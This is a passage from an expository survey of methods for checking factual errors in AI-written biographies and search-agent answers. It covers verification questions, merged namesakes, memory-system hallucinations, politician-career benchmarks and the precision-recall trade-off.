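When judges working from memory made mistakes, they mostly accepted wrong answers. One accepted Erica Campbell as the singer of the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*, while SAGE found that Melonie Daniels sang it. A full check takes about 27 seconds and costs less than half a cent. With a different search engine, however, the AmbigQA score for three rounds dropped from 0.91 to 0.70.

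The web is a much larger evidence scope than one biography, so a search could well find the page that confirms the course in Lisbon, but it could also find the chemist in Leeds. Badshah and colleagues don't rate the credibility of sources, so several pages with the same mistake can outweigh a correct one. Their judge has only two verdicts, so an unverifiable answer has to count as true or false. Because nobody has marked which facts on the web belong in an answer, SAGE has no equivalent of the questions made from a source and can't measure omissions.

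### Tests on search agents

*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses verification questions to check the answers of a search agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its checker, DeepVerifier, condenses the record of a run into a list of the pages visited and the facts taken from them. It compares this list with 13 known kinds of failure and writes up to three questions about the points that look weakest, such as whether a page really contains a particular claim. Another agent looks up the answers to these questions, and a judge accepts or rejects the search agent's final answer.

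This checker and two reduced versions were run on web-browsing tasks from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. The published percentages correspond to 90 answers, 42 of them wrong.

| Version | Wrong answers caught (of 42) | Right answers rejected (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Full checker | 30 (71.43%) | 10 |
| Questions, but nobody looks up the replies | 6 (14.29%) | 0 |
| Lookups, but no separate questions | 20 (47.62%) | 3 |

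Without lookups, the judge caught only obvious failures, such as a run that had broken down. When the checker didn't use separate questions, it tended to redo the whole task and repeat the agent's mistakes. The full checker caught far more wrong answers, but it also rejected about one right answer in five. It gave the correct verdict on 68 of the 90 answers, only three more than the version without questions.

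That tradeoff makes sense if a rejection just sends the agent back to try again. When Wan and colleagues did this on all of GAIA, accuracy rose from about 52% to 60% by the fourth round, then fell slightly as the checker kept rejecting some right answers.

*FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead makes its questions from the user's request. If a puzzle has six clues, each becomes a question about the proposed answer, and the checker searches for evidence and marks each clue as supported, contradicted or not found. The agent proposes up to four answers, and the method picks the one with the largest share of supported clues. Across four search benchmarks, this raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 59.2% with a single attempt to 67.4%. Most of the gain came from having several attempts, since asking the model to merge four answers into one gave 66.3%.

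Counting missing evidence as support for an answer removed nearly all the benefit of checking. When Zhao and colleagues treated "not found" this way, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, close to the 49.5% of a single attempt.

Both tests grade only the final answer, so neither shows how many invented claims the questions would find in a long report. DeepFact-Eval, another verifier that asks questions, checks the claims in such reports. To check for omissions, *Don't Stop Early* (2026) uses 124 prepared questions on reports written for sales teams and rates each reply from 1 to 5. Specialists helped choose the questions, but many of the candidate questions came from reports by existing agents, and a fact that all those agents missed would not have produced a question. The rating also measures depth and usefulness, so a detailed false reply might score well.

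Another test shows why abstentions need to be counted separately. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions about images. With plain retrieval, the agent gave hallucinated answers to 62.5% of the questions and right answers to 27.9%. The best-scoring system gave hallucinated answers to 2.9% and right answers to 14.4%, leaving about 83% of the questions unanswered.

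### Where the questions fail

A verification question can assume the false claim it is meant to test. Suppose a checker uses the profile to write the question "When did Varnholt run the dam project in Peru?" The correct answer is that the biography mentions no such project. But the biography says that a project occupied her from 2015 to 2017, and a model may wrongly answer with those dates. They match the profile, so the checker accepts the invented project. The question in the first table, about what she did in those years, avoids this problem because it doesn't mention Peru.

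Models are prone to this mistake. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), the factual accuracy of GPT-OSS 20B at medium reasoning effort fell from 78.8% to 29.6% between the weakest and strongest levels of presupposition. The accuracy of Qwen 3 8B with reasoning on fell from 80.0% to 55.2%.

A false detail in the question can also cause the opposite error, making a true claim look false. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, give the example of a summary in which someone has collected matchbox labels for 15 years. The article mentions the labels but not the 15 years, so it has no answer to the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?", and the checker marks the labels as false. In one set of faulty summaries, 44.8% of QuestEval's questions contained invented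 material copied from the summary, as did 93.1% of the questions from a similar measure. These measures could often detect that a summary contained an error, but they were worse at locating it than a simple check for words missing from the article. Using questions written by people didn't solve the problem.

These checkers also miss errors that none of their questions cover. They build questions around names and noun phrases, and Kamoi and colleagues found that about 26% of the erroneous words lay outside these. Suppose an answer claims that Varnholt led the Tarrow survey, but according to the source she only assisted on it. The question "Which survey did Varnholt work on?" has the same answer in both texts, so it would not expose the false claim.

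Asking more questions helps. The correlation between QAGS and human judgment rose from 0.42 with five questions to 0.58 with fifty. But covering a complex text completely is hard. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) found that a question-based measure of omissions often failed to capture all the relevant statements. Asking too few questions is especially risky with search agents, because their wrong answers fit much of the evidence. In a small sample from FineVerify, the checker marked 67 of 83 clues as supported for wrong answers by Gemini 3 Flash, and human reviewers agreed with nearly all of the checker's verdicts.

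Finally, two replies can use the same words but refer to different people. One BrowseComp-Plus question describes the author of an article about an animated film as a past winner of the Henry Adams Medal, an architecture prize. A checker that only compared names would have accepted that clue, but FineVerify marked it "not found" because no document showed that the author and the medallist were the same person. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that they were different people with the same name, and corrected the question.

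One remedy is to add an identifying detail to each question, such as "Where did the hydrologist Ilse Varnholt, who led the Tarrow survey, take her doctorate?" This rules out the chemist in Leeds only if the detail is true, and a detail taken from the answer under test may be false. Kamoi and colleagues found the same trade-off in summaries, where short questions were often too vague to answer and longer ones contained more of the summaries' errors.

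## Biographies that merge people with the same name

Adding an identifying detail to a question helps only if the checker can also match each page to the person it describes. Otherwise, a claim about one person can pass because a page about someone else with the same name supports it. Chiang and Lee (2024) show in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that a whole biography can pass this way even though it mixes facts about different people and describes no real person.

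One example is a biography of Dick Hanley by Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023. It says that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia lists two men with that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football coach who died in December 1970. Each date is right for one of them, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the swimmer died in his thirties.

FActScore measures the share of claims that the source supports. It checks each claim separately, so this biography scores 100% as long as the coach's page counts as evidence for the death date. Checking citations has the same weakness. If the model cites the swimmer's page for the birth and the coach's page for the death, each page supports the claim it is cited for.

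### Allowing only one person's page

FActScore is

(1 / |A|) × Σ [C supports a], summed over every claim a in A.

A is the list of claims in the biography, |A| is the number of claims, and C is the whole source. The bracket equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't.

Chiang and Lee's repaired measure, D-FActScore (short for Disambig-FActScore), keeps this arithmetic but changes what may count as support.

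1. Sort the claims into groups. Two claims go together if a reader with no knowledge of the subject might take them to be about the same person.

2. Link each group to one real person, choosing the one whose page supports the largest share of the group's claims.

3. Check the claims in the group against that person's page and no other.

The formula becomes

(1 / |A|) × Σ [Cᵢ supports a], summed over every group Aᵢ and every claim a in it,

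where Cᵢ is the page of the person linked to group i. The Hanley biography forms one group, so either the birth date or the death date has to fail.

Another biography in the study is about John Hemming, a historian and explorer born in Vancouver in 1935 and raised in England. Partway through, it says he attended Clapham Grammar School and earned a physics degree from Magdalen College, Oxford. In fact, a second John Hemming attended the school, and a third earned the degree. Each claim is supported by at least one Wikipedia page, so the FActScore is 100%. But the text reads as the life of one man, so all the claims form one group. The historian's page supports most of them, but not all, so the D-FActScore is 71%. In a biography of 21 claims, the average length in the study, that would mean 15 claims passed and six failed.

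Covering several people isn't an error if the text keeps them apart. One answer about Joseph F. Smith describes a president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, born in 1838, and then a congressman from Pennsylvania, born in 1920. A reader can see that these are two men, so there are two groups, each with its own page, and the answer scores 87% on both measures.

The invented profile of the hydrologist Ilse Varnholt is a milder case. Suppose the checker has both her biography and the page of the chemist in Leeds with the same name. If either page can support a claim, seven of the ten claims pass, including the doctorate from Leeds. D-FActScore links the whole profile to the hydrologist, so the doctorate claim fails and the score is 6/10.

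The linking rule is lenient because it always picks the person who makes the group look most accurate, regardless of whom the user meant. If a user asked about the hydrologist and the agent returned an error-free biography of the chemist, the D-FActScore would be 100%. The rule was reasonable in Chiang and Lee's experiment, where the models received only a name and could write about anyone with that name. For a search agent, the checker should identify the person from the user's request.

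### How much the scores fell

To see how often models merge people, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a set of 500 names picked at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name belongs to 4.6 people on average. For each name, a search tool retrieved five 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and a model used them to write a biography with citations. The passages covered about 2.2 people with the name on average. They came with article titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models often had enough information to tell the people apart.

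Three freelance fact-checkers labelled 300 of the biographies, 100 from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Drop in points | Biographies a reader would see | People the claims came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Chiang and Lee's summary figure, a drop of 8% to 16%, covers only Tulu and Llama. ChatGPT lost less because it usually wrote a separate biography for each person. Llama almost always wrote a single biography, even when the passages were about different people. It scored higher than Tulu on the old measure but lower on the new one. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate, while Tulu copied less but separated people better.

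Merging may not explain the whole drop. FActScore accepts support from any Wikipedia page, but D-FActScore accepts it only from the person's own page. A true claim that appears only on another page, such as Zamfir Arbore's work for the newspaper *Românul*, would therefore count as supported under FActScore but not under D-FActScore. This could account for some of ChatGPT's 6.2-point drop, since ChatGPT described nearly as many separate people as its claims were about, which suggests it merged few of them.

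Grouping claims by what a reader "might think" was more reliable than judging single claims, although it sounds subjective. When two annotators labelled the same biography, they agreed on the number of people it described in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. They agreed on 74% to 85% of the verdicts on single claims.

An automatic version, in which language models do the grouping and checking, ranked the three models in the same order but found smaller drops. Llama's was 8.9 points instead of 16.4, and ChatGPT's was 2.4 instead of 6.2. On all 500 names, the automatic drops for five models ranged from 1.5 to 8.6 points. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters did only slightly better than the one with 13 billion. It included more people in each biography but still didn't separate them properly.

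These models date from 2023, and current ones are far stronger, so the percentages don't estimate today's rates. But FActScore's weakness doesn't depend on the model. Any check that tests claims one at a time has the same weakness if the source covers several people with the same name.

In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) found similar confusion with short questions. Each of their 36,098 questions contains a name shared by several people, places or things, and the model receives documents about more than one of them. A complete answer covers every namesake and makes clear which details belong to which, while a merged answer combines details about several namesakes without separating them.

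One test question was when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama-2-7b merged them into a single Senator Grundy who had served in both periods. GPT-4 named both men and answered correctly for both, but it gave complete answers to only about 38% of the questions tested. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised that to 58%.

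The main difficulty was keeping the namesakes apart, not reading the documents. The models were scored from 0 to 1 on whether they gave each answer with the name it belongs to. They scored 0.70 to 0.80 when they saw one relevant document at a time, but all scored below 0.5 when they saw the documents about all the namesakes together.

### Putting the identity into the claim

D-FActScore narrows the evidence, while *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) adds just enough detail to each claim to show whom it is about. For example, "Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships" becomes a claim about Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, so a page about another Ann Jansson should no longer support it.

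A language model first uses its stored knowledge to check whether several people share the name, and picks a type of detail that separates them, such as profession or year of birth. It then rewrites the claim using the rest of the answer. Too much detail is also a problem, because if the claim included Jansson's birthday, a page that confirmed the medal but not the birthday would no longer support it.

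Gunjal and Durrett tested the method on 726 human-labelled claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies, with the pages of all the namesakes as evidence. The checker correctly rejected 22.4% of the unsupported claims without the added detail and 38.8% with it. Accuracy on the supported claims rose from 77.5% to 81.5%. For these claims, a verdict counted as correct only if the page that supported the claim was about the right person.

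Despite the improvement, more than 60% of the unsupported claims still went undetected. In a sample of 25 rewritten claims, about a quarter were still ambiguous and another quarter had more detail than they needed. The first step also relies on the model's memory, which may include two journalists with the same name but probably not an obscure chemist in Leeds.

### Namesakes and swapped roles

Two of the false claims in the Varnholt profile attach a real fact to the wrong person, but they need different checks. The Leeds doctorate is a wrong-entity claim, which the namesake's page supports. The Hallin Medal is a misattributed experience, and Varnholt's own biography names the actual winner.

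Google's AI summaries have produced both errors. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reports that a summary falsely described the Canadian fiddler as a sex offender because it had merged his biography with that of another man with the same last name. The First Nation that was due to host his concert cancelled it and later apologised. MacIsaac has since sued Google, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

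An article from UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, reports that Google's summary named a graphic designer as the alleged murderer of a child who had disappeared in 1970. The designer had illustrated a 2025 *Sydney Morning Herald* story about the killing, and the newspaper had credited the designer correctly. The error did not involve a shared name.

The table shows how three checks would treat the two errors in the Varnholt profile.

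| What the checker accepts as support | Doctorate from Leeds | Hallin Medal |
|---|---|---|
| A statement on any retrieved page, including the chemist's | Missed | Caught |
| A statement in the hydrologist's biography | Caught | Caught |
| The words "Leeds" or "Hallin Medal" anywhere in the hydrologist's biography | Caught | Missed |

The judge can reject the doctorate claim by using only evidence about the right person. But that person's biography also mentions the medal, so to reject the medal claim the judge has to read who won it.

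Verification questions need to differ in the same way. The question about the medal should ask who received it, while the question about the doctorate should specify which Ilse Varnholt is meant and ask what doctorate she has, if any. Asking "Who has a doctorate from Leeds?" would return the name Ilse Varnholt from the chemist's page, and the false claim would pass.

Scores based on matching words are especially poor at detecting swaps. If a model had given Felix Grundy's dates to Joseph and Joseph's to Felix, every expected name and date would still appear in the answer, and AmbigDocs would count it as complete. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this gap, though they found no such swap in the 600 answers they inspected. D-FActScore should catch the error if the answer contains enough other facts about each senator to link him to the right page. If the answer contains little besides the dates,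 the linking rule could match each man to the other's page.

A search agent can make a claim about the wrong entity even when the names differ. UTS also reports on a Munich court case in which Google's summary linked two publishers to scams, citing a law firm's warning notice about a different company. The court issued a preliminary ruling that Google was directly responsible for the false claims, and Google said it would appeal. A checker could have found this error by reading which company the notice named, but reading the cited page isn't enough when the names are the same.

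### Recent agents

Less evidence exists on newer agents, and the two most relevant studies from 2026 don't measure confusion between namesakes directly.

In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles dossiers on medical researchers, using mainly GPT-5.1. In July 2026 they ran it on ten scholars at a Chicago university. The agent starts from a name, an institution and any grant records the university holds, then searches five research databases and the web.

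The scholar's profiles, such as a university homepage or an entry in the researcher registry ORCID, determine whom the dossier describes. Arvan and colleagues tested profiles separately because an error there spreads to every publication, grant and summary, but they did not count how often this happened. Under the released instructions, the agent should compare affiliations, research fields, co-authors and ORCID records, and treat results with the same name as different people. If it still can't tell whether a finding is about the scholar, it should keep the finding but mark it as uncertain.

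Two staff members reviewed 507 findings, and at least one of them rejected 93.

| Main reason for rejection | Findings |
|---|---|
| Weak source | 33 |
| Not a completed impact | 22 |
| "Wrong attribution" | 16 |
| No source given | 8 |
| Wrong category | 8 |
| Broken or mismatched link | 4 |
| Irrelevant | 2 |

"Wrong attribution" here means that the scholar had played too small a part in a grant or project, not that the scholar was confused with someone else. The reviewers could also reject a finding for being about the wrong person, but this was not a main reason for any of the 93.

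This is encouraging, but ten scholars are too few to include many with close namesakes, and the agent knew each scholar's institution from the start. The reviewers also didn't check each publication. The agent takes publications from databases after matching the author, so Arvan and colleagues consider checking the profile sufficient. The agent's instructions say a typical scholar has 20 to 80 publications, so hundreds of entries across the ten dossiers may depend on ten matches. If a database had listed two people's papers under one author, the error wouldn't show up in the profile.

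*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial agent products on 94 tasks from seven companies. Eleven of the tasks ask for research reports on technology. The researchers classified about 10% of the information-retrieval failures in these reports as "attribution confusion", in which an agent finds the right paper but mixes in details from other search results.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the correct paper but credited it to Tsinghua University and ByteDance instead of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Lu and colleagues think the affiliation probably came from another paper published around the same time. If so, the error is a wrong-entity claim about a paper, and checking the affiliation against the paper's first page would expose it.

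The 10% is a rough share of failures, not of claims, so it doesn't show how often a reader would encounter such an error. The category also covers more than confusion of sources. It includes a misreading by another model, GLM-5, whose report reversed a paper's main finding.

### No reference page, or the same profession

D-FActScore works on Wikipedia because each person has a page and each page covers one person. Most people don't have such a page. Chiang and Lee give the example of a doctoral student whose web presence consists of a LinkedIn profile and some pages on Semantic Scholar, a database of papers. Before checking any claims, the checker has to work out which of these pages belong to the same person, for instance by looking for a homepage that links to both. If it groups the pages wrongly, its verdicts will be wrong too, even if it understands each page correctly.

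The measure can even reverse the verdicts if the namesake has a page and the subject doesn't. Suppose the only reference page for an Ilse Varnholt is the chemist's. The linking rule then matches the hydrologist's profile to that page. The six sound claims fail, the doctorate from Leeds passes, and the score is 1/10. A checker should therefore be able to conclude that no page matches and call the claims unverifiable.

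Language models can help sort pages. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tests whether they can tell if two records describe the same entity. With an optimised prompt, a fairly small model reached an F1 score of 98.23%, which combines the share of true matches it found with the share of its reported matches that were correct. The prompt's instructions are to look for contradictions, such as different dates or identification numbers, and to call the records a match if there are none.

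That rule suits detailed records, but short web pages often contain too little to contradict each other. A staff page that gives Varnholt's job and a graduation list that gives her namesake's degree don't conflict, so the rule would merge them. In a biography, a wrong match can attach a criminal conviction to an innocent person, so requiring a positive link, such as a shared employer and matching dates, would be safer.

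Even positive links can mislead when two people work in the same field. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) used two Claude models to compare 372 pairs of similar author names in transportation research, based on the authors' journals, paper titles and shared co-authors. Both models were highly confident that seven pairs were the same person. Manual review confirmed six, but the seventh pair, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, were different people connected to the same research lab, and their shared co-authors had misled both models. A checker would have even less evidence to distinguish two people whose first names also matched.

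A shared profession also makes the score understate the error. Suppose a biography takes six claims from one politician's page and four from a namesake's. If the first politician's page supports none of those four, the D-FActScore is 60%. If the namesake was in the same party and sat in the same parliament, the first page may support two of the four by coincidence, and the score rises to 80%. The biography still merges two people, and a reader is less likely to notice because nothing seems out of place.

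Settling the person's identity before the main search can avoid much of this. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that compiles an expert's public work into instructions for AI agents. The tool first runs one web search and uses a language model to check whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user chooses the person, and if no user is present, the tool stops and requires an identifying detail. This check takes little compute, but one search will mostly turn up people who are prominent online, so it would probably separate an economist from a basketball coach but could easily miss the second of two hydrologists.

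## Missing facts and invented facts in records of a person's life

A biography can be about the right person and still leave out things that happened or add things that didn't. To count both kinds of error, a checker needs a full list of what the record should contain, which is hard to get for a real life. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by using invented lives. The benchmark, first published in November 2025, tests memory systems, which pick out facts from a user's conversations with an AI assistant, store them as short notes, and look them up to answer later questions.

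### Invented users and annotated conversations

The researchers used language models to help make up 20 users and give each one a timeline of job changes, illnesses and shifting tastes. They then generated conversations in which the users mention these events, so they knew in advance which facts a system should store.

Each fact is a sentence stating, for example, that a user called Martin Mark is considering a new career because his job affects his mental health. It has a date, a weight for importance and, if it replaces an older fact, the older version. The benchmark contains about 15,000 of these facts and 3,467 questions. Every question comes with a reference answer and the facts needed to reach it, so a checker can see whether a wrong answer happened because the system never stored a needed fact. Eight annotators reviewed 700 conversations and judged 95.7% of the items correct.

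For 828 of the questions, the right answer is that the user never gave that information. Another 769 contain a false premise that the system should correct. The conversations also contain 2,648 false suggestions, in which the assistant mentions something untrue about the user and the user doesn't confirm it.

The two versions have the same facts and questions. The medium version has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. The long version adds unrelated exchanges on mathematics and general knowledge, which bring the total to about a million.

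### Scoring storage, updates and answers

HaluMem runs its tests after each conversation and scores three stages separately. For extraction, recall is the share of the annotated facts that the system stored in full, and accuracy measures how well the conversation supports the stored notes. For updating, the benchmark counts how many changed facts the system updated correctly, updated wrongly or missed. For question answering, GPT-4o writes an answer from the notes the system retrieves and also acts as the judge.

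The judge marks an answer as hallucinated if it contradicts the facts or gives a definite reply to a question that has no definite answer. It marks an answer as an omission if it is incomplete, or if it says "I don't know" when the conversations contain the fact. An answer that is both incomplete and false counts as hallucinated.

In the table, each group of three figures gives the percentages of questions that the system answered correctly, answered with a hallucination, or failed by omission.

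| System | Facts stored, medium | Correct / hallucinated / omitted, medium | Facts stored, long | Correct / hallucinated / omitted, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 67.2 / 15.2 / 17.6 | 81.9% | 64.4 / 16.6 / 19.0 |
| Zep | Not measured | 55.5 / 21.9 / 22.6 | Not measured | 50.2 / 22.5 / 27.3 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 54.7 / 19.3 / 26.1 | 2.2% | 32.4 / 21.8 / 45.7 |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 54.1 / 22.2 / 23.7 | 53.0% | 53.8 / 22.2 / 24.0 |
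| Mem0 | 42.9% | 53.0 / 19.2 / 27.8 | 3.2% | 28.1 / 17.3 / 54.6 |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 35.3 / 30.0 / 34.7 | 6.2% | 33.6 / 29.5 / 37.0 |

Six of the nine authors work for MemTensor, the company that makes MemOS, so MemOS's first place needs independent confirmation. Newer systems have outscored it. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% correct, 10.2% hallucinated and 16.7% omitted on the medium version.

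Systems that stored more facts also stored more false ones. On the medium version, MemOS stored 55% of the assistant's false suggestions and Memobase stored only 19%, but Memobase also missed most of the true facts. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) found a more extreme example of this tradeoff in AtomMem, which had the most accurate notes of the systems compared but missed most of the useful facts.

### How a lost fact becomes an omission or an invention

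One of the users in HaluMem prefers Labradors at first, then Golden Retrievers after visiting a friend. Suppose someone asks which dogs he likes best. If the system stored neither preference, the model may answer "I don't know", which is an omission, or "poodles", which is an invention. If the system stored only the first preference, the model will probably answer "Labradors". The judge would label that a hallucination, although the answer came from a real note and the error was a missed update.

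In Mem0's results, lost facts led mainly to omissions. Between the medium and long versions, the share of facts it stored fell from 42.9% to 3.2%. Correct answers fell by 24.9 points and omissions rose by 26.8 points, while hallucinated answers fell slightly. Memobase also stored very little of the long version, but it hallucinated on 29.5% of the questions, compared with 17.3% for Mem0. Both systems were tested with the same answering model and nearly identical instructions. Memobase's notes were less accurate, so it may more often have given the model a wrong note to copy on questions where Mem0 gave it nothing.

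In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of memory. They trained each user's history into a model's parameters so that it could answer without looking anything up. When they repeated HaluMem questions after many more conversations, the model gave invented answers for most of the facts it had lost.

| Later conversations | Correct | Hallucinated | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
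| 0 | 59.9% | 33.0% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 39.0% | 49.8% | 11.2% |
| 80 | 32.4% | 54.7% | 12.9% |

Between the first and last rows, correct answers fell by 27.5 points and hallucinated answers rose by 21.7, so false answers replaced about four fifths of the lost correct ones. That share is approximate because the last row covers only 364 of the original 1,438 questions. Fang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what a model can inspect. When a search of stored notes returns nothing relevant, the model has evidence that the fact is missing. It had no such signal when answering from its parameters, and it produced specific salaries and body weights that no user had mentioned.

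A system can also have a low hallucination rate because it missed facts earlier. On the long version, Mem0 got only 0.03% of the updates wrong, but it missed 98.5% of them. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can't update a fact it never stored, so few facts reached the stage where an update could go wrong.

Storing facts well doesn't guarantee good answers either. *MemReader* (2026) describes a system that stored 96.6% of the facts in the medium version, but MemOS answered more questions correctly and hallucinated less.

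### Politicians' careers as dated posts

*PolitNuggets* (Zhu, May 2026) applies similar counts to real people. Agents search the web and reconstruct the lives of 400 politicians, half of them American. The benchmark divides each career into posts, each with a role, an organisation, and a start and end year. For example, one entry for the Norwegian politician Erik Solheim lists him as a consultant at Norges Handikapforbund, a disability organisation, from 1985 to 1987.

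An agent gets credit for finding a position the person held if the role, organisation and years match. A stricter score also requires the exact title and months that are off by no more than one.

No complete list of these careers exists, so Zhu pooled the posts that agents found in many runs. A judge kept those that the saved web pages supported. If an agent proposes a post outside the pool, the judge checks that agent's saved pages and adds the post if they support it. Coverage is recall against this pool, and the share of unsupported posts is 1 minus precision. Both measures exclude facts already on Wikipedia, because the test is about finding obscure ones.

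These rules make the agents look better than they are. A post that no agent found never enters the pool, so it doesn't count as missing. The judge is also told to choose "likely true" when the evidence is thin. A separate check of 2,243 accepted facts found that 82 (3.7%) were wrong.

The table shows results for agents that started with the politician's Wikipedia page.

| Agent | Unsupported posts, US | Posts missed, US | Unsupported posts, elsewhere | Posts missed, elsewhere |
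|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 8.8% | 32.2% | 10.8% | 42.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 11.0% | 29.7% | 12.8% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 47.1% | 13.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3, larger model | 18.4% | 61.7% | 24.0% | 69.0% |

Zhu concludes that the agents mostly miss facts and seldom make them up. These figures support that conclusion, but the stricter score does not. For American politicians, Grok's precision fell from 0.890 to 0.595 when months and exact titles had to match, a larger drop than in its recall (0.703 to 0.452). Many of the positions it listed were therefore real but had a wrong detail.

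Solheim's biography shows the usual pattern. The agent entirely missed seven of the 18 career posts in the reference list, including a period as special adviser at the foreign ministry and several advisory roles after 2018. All 13 career entries it did give had support. The reference list is also incomplete, since it omits two of those entries, the posts at the Europe-Asia Center and the Global Renewables Alliance.

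### What more searching changed

Zhu compared agents given the Wikipedia page at the start with agents that weren't and had to search more. Without the page, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rose from 13.5 search steps to 18.0, and Grok 4 Fast's rose from 11.2 to 14.5. This is Zhu's closest comparison for the effect of more searching, which wasn't tested by itself.

| Agent and region | Precision with the page | Precision without | Recall with the page | Recall without |
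|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, US | 0.896 | 0.841 | 0.529 | 0.580 |
| Gemini, elsewhere | 0.867 | 0.813 | 0.579 | 0.513 |
| Grok, US | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.703 | 0.691 |
| Grok, elsewhere | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.620 | 0.614 |

Coverage improved only for Gemini on American politicians, and Gemini's share of unsupported posts rose by about five percentage points in both regions. Grok's results barely changed. The extra searching may have mostly replaced what the Wikipedia page would have supplied.

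A companion study found a much larger gain because it compared searching with not searching. In *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model extract careers either from Wikipedia alone or from a report by an agent that had made 15 to 25 searches. The agent's reports raised recall by 31.4 points and lowered precision by 5.2 points. The researchers consider this a good trade-off for most empirical work.

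False posts increase more than the drop in precision suggests, because the agent's list is also longer. Suppose a group of politicians held 100 posts, and extraction from Wikipedia has a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.89. It lists 60 true posts and about 7 false ones. With the changes that Zhu and colleagues measured, the agent lists about 91 true posts and 18 false ones. The number of false posts has more than doubled, but the 31 extra true posts may well be worth it if someone can check the list.

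Models sometimes omit facts that are in the pages they have retrieved. In another experiment, the model received the same retrieved pages either in full (about 300,000 tokens) or as selected passages (about 30,000). Compared with Wikipedia alone, the full pages raised recall by 8.8 points and the selected passages raised it by 17.2. People also overlook facts in long texts. When models and trained human coders worked from the same encyclopedia articles on Chinese officials, the leading models' recall of the posts the officials had held was 10 to 16 points higher than the coders'.

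### A subject who knows the whole truth

A person can often settle claims about their own life that a pool of web pages can't. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked dozens of language models for "biography of Martin Monperrus" and checked the answers himself. He is a software researcher with no known namesake, so a false claim about him can't be true of someone else with his name.

He could reject claims that a checker working from documents would have to call unverifiable. For example, Grok 4 listed photography among his interests, and he says it is not one of them. Other models gave him a wrong birth year, a postdoctoral position at McGill, and research prizes he never won. In a case of misattributed experience, DeepSeek's model credited him with RepairThemAll, a tool his former students made without him.

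Of the 33 models in his ranking, 13 made no false claims, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro four and Grok 4 nine. The models answered a single short prompt through APIs, presumably from memory, so the ranking is weak evidence about search agents.

A test on one person can't show how a model treats other people. Monperrus has an academic career with public traces, and a model might invent far more about a nurse or a shopkeeper, or refuse to answer. With one answer per model, a difference of one or two false claims may also be chance. A model that makes 20 independent claims, all true, could still have an underlying error rate of 14%, since 0.86 to the power of 20 is about 5%. Because Monperrus has no namesake, his case can't show how often models mix up facts about people who share a name. The published list of corrections may also help later models get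 this one biography right.

Monperrus doesn't count omissions, so a model that wrote only "Martin Monperrus is a computer scientist" would tie for first place. The shortest answer, by GPT-5-nano, did tie for first. The longest, by GPT-OSS-20B, was eight times as long and came last.

### Two agents with the same F1

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall that QuestEval also uses, is easier to understand when the formula uses counts:

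F1 = 2 × true posts listed / (2 × true posts listed + invented posts + omitted posts).

The formula counts invented and omitted posts the same way, so you can't tell from the score which kind of error an agent made. Suppose two agents each reconstruct the career of a politician who held 18 posts. Agent A lists only the posts it rates as certain, while Agent B also lists those it rates as likely.

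| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True posts listed | 12 | 18 |
| Posts omitted | 6 | 0 |
| Posts invented | 0 | 9 |
| Precision | 12/12 = 1.00 | 18/27 = 0.67 |
| Recall | 12/18 = 0.67 | 18/18 = 1.00 |
| F1 | 24/(24 + 6) = 0.80 | 36/(36 + 9) = 0.80 |

Anyone who copies B's list into a newspaper profile will print nine falsehoods, while copying A's list will introduce none. But B's list is more useful to a researcher who plans to verify every entry, because checking will expose the nine invented posts among B's 27 but won't reveal the six posts missing from A's list of 12.

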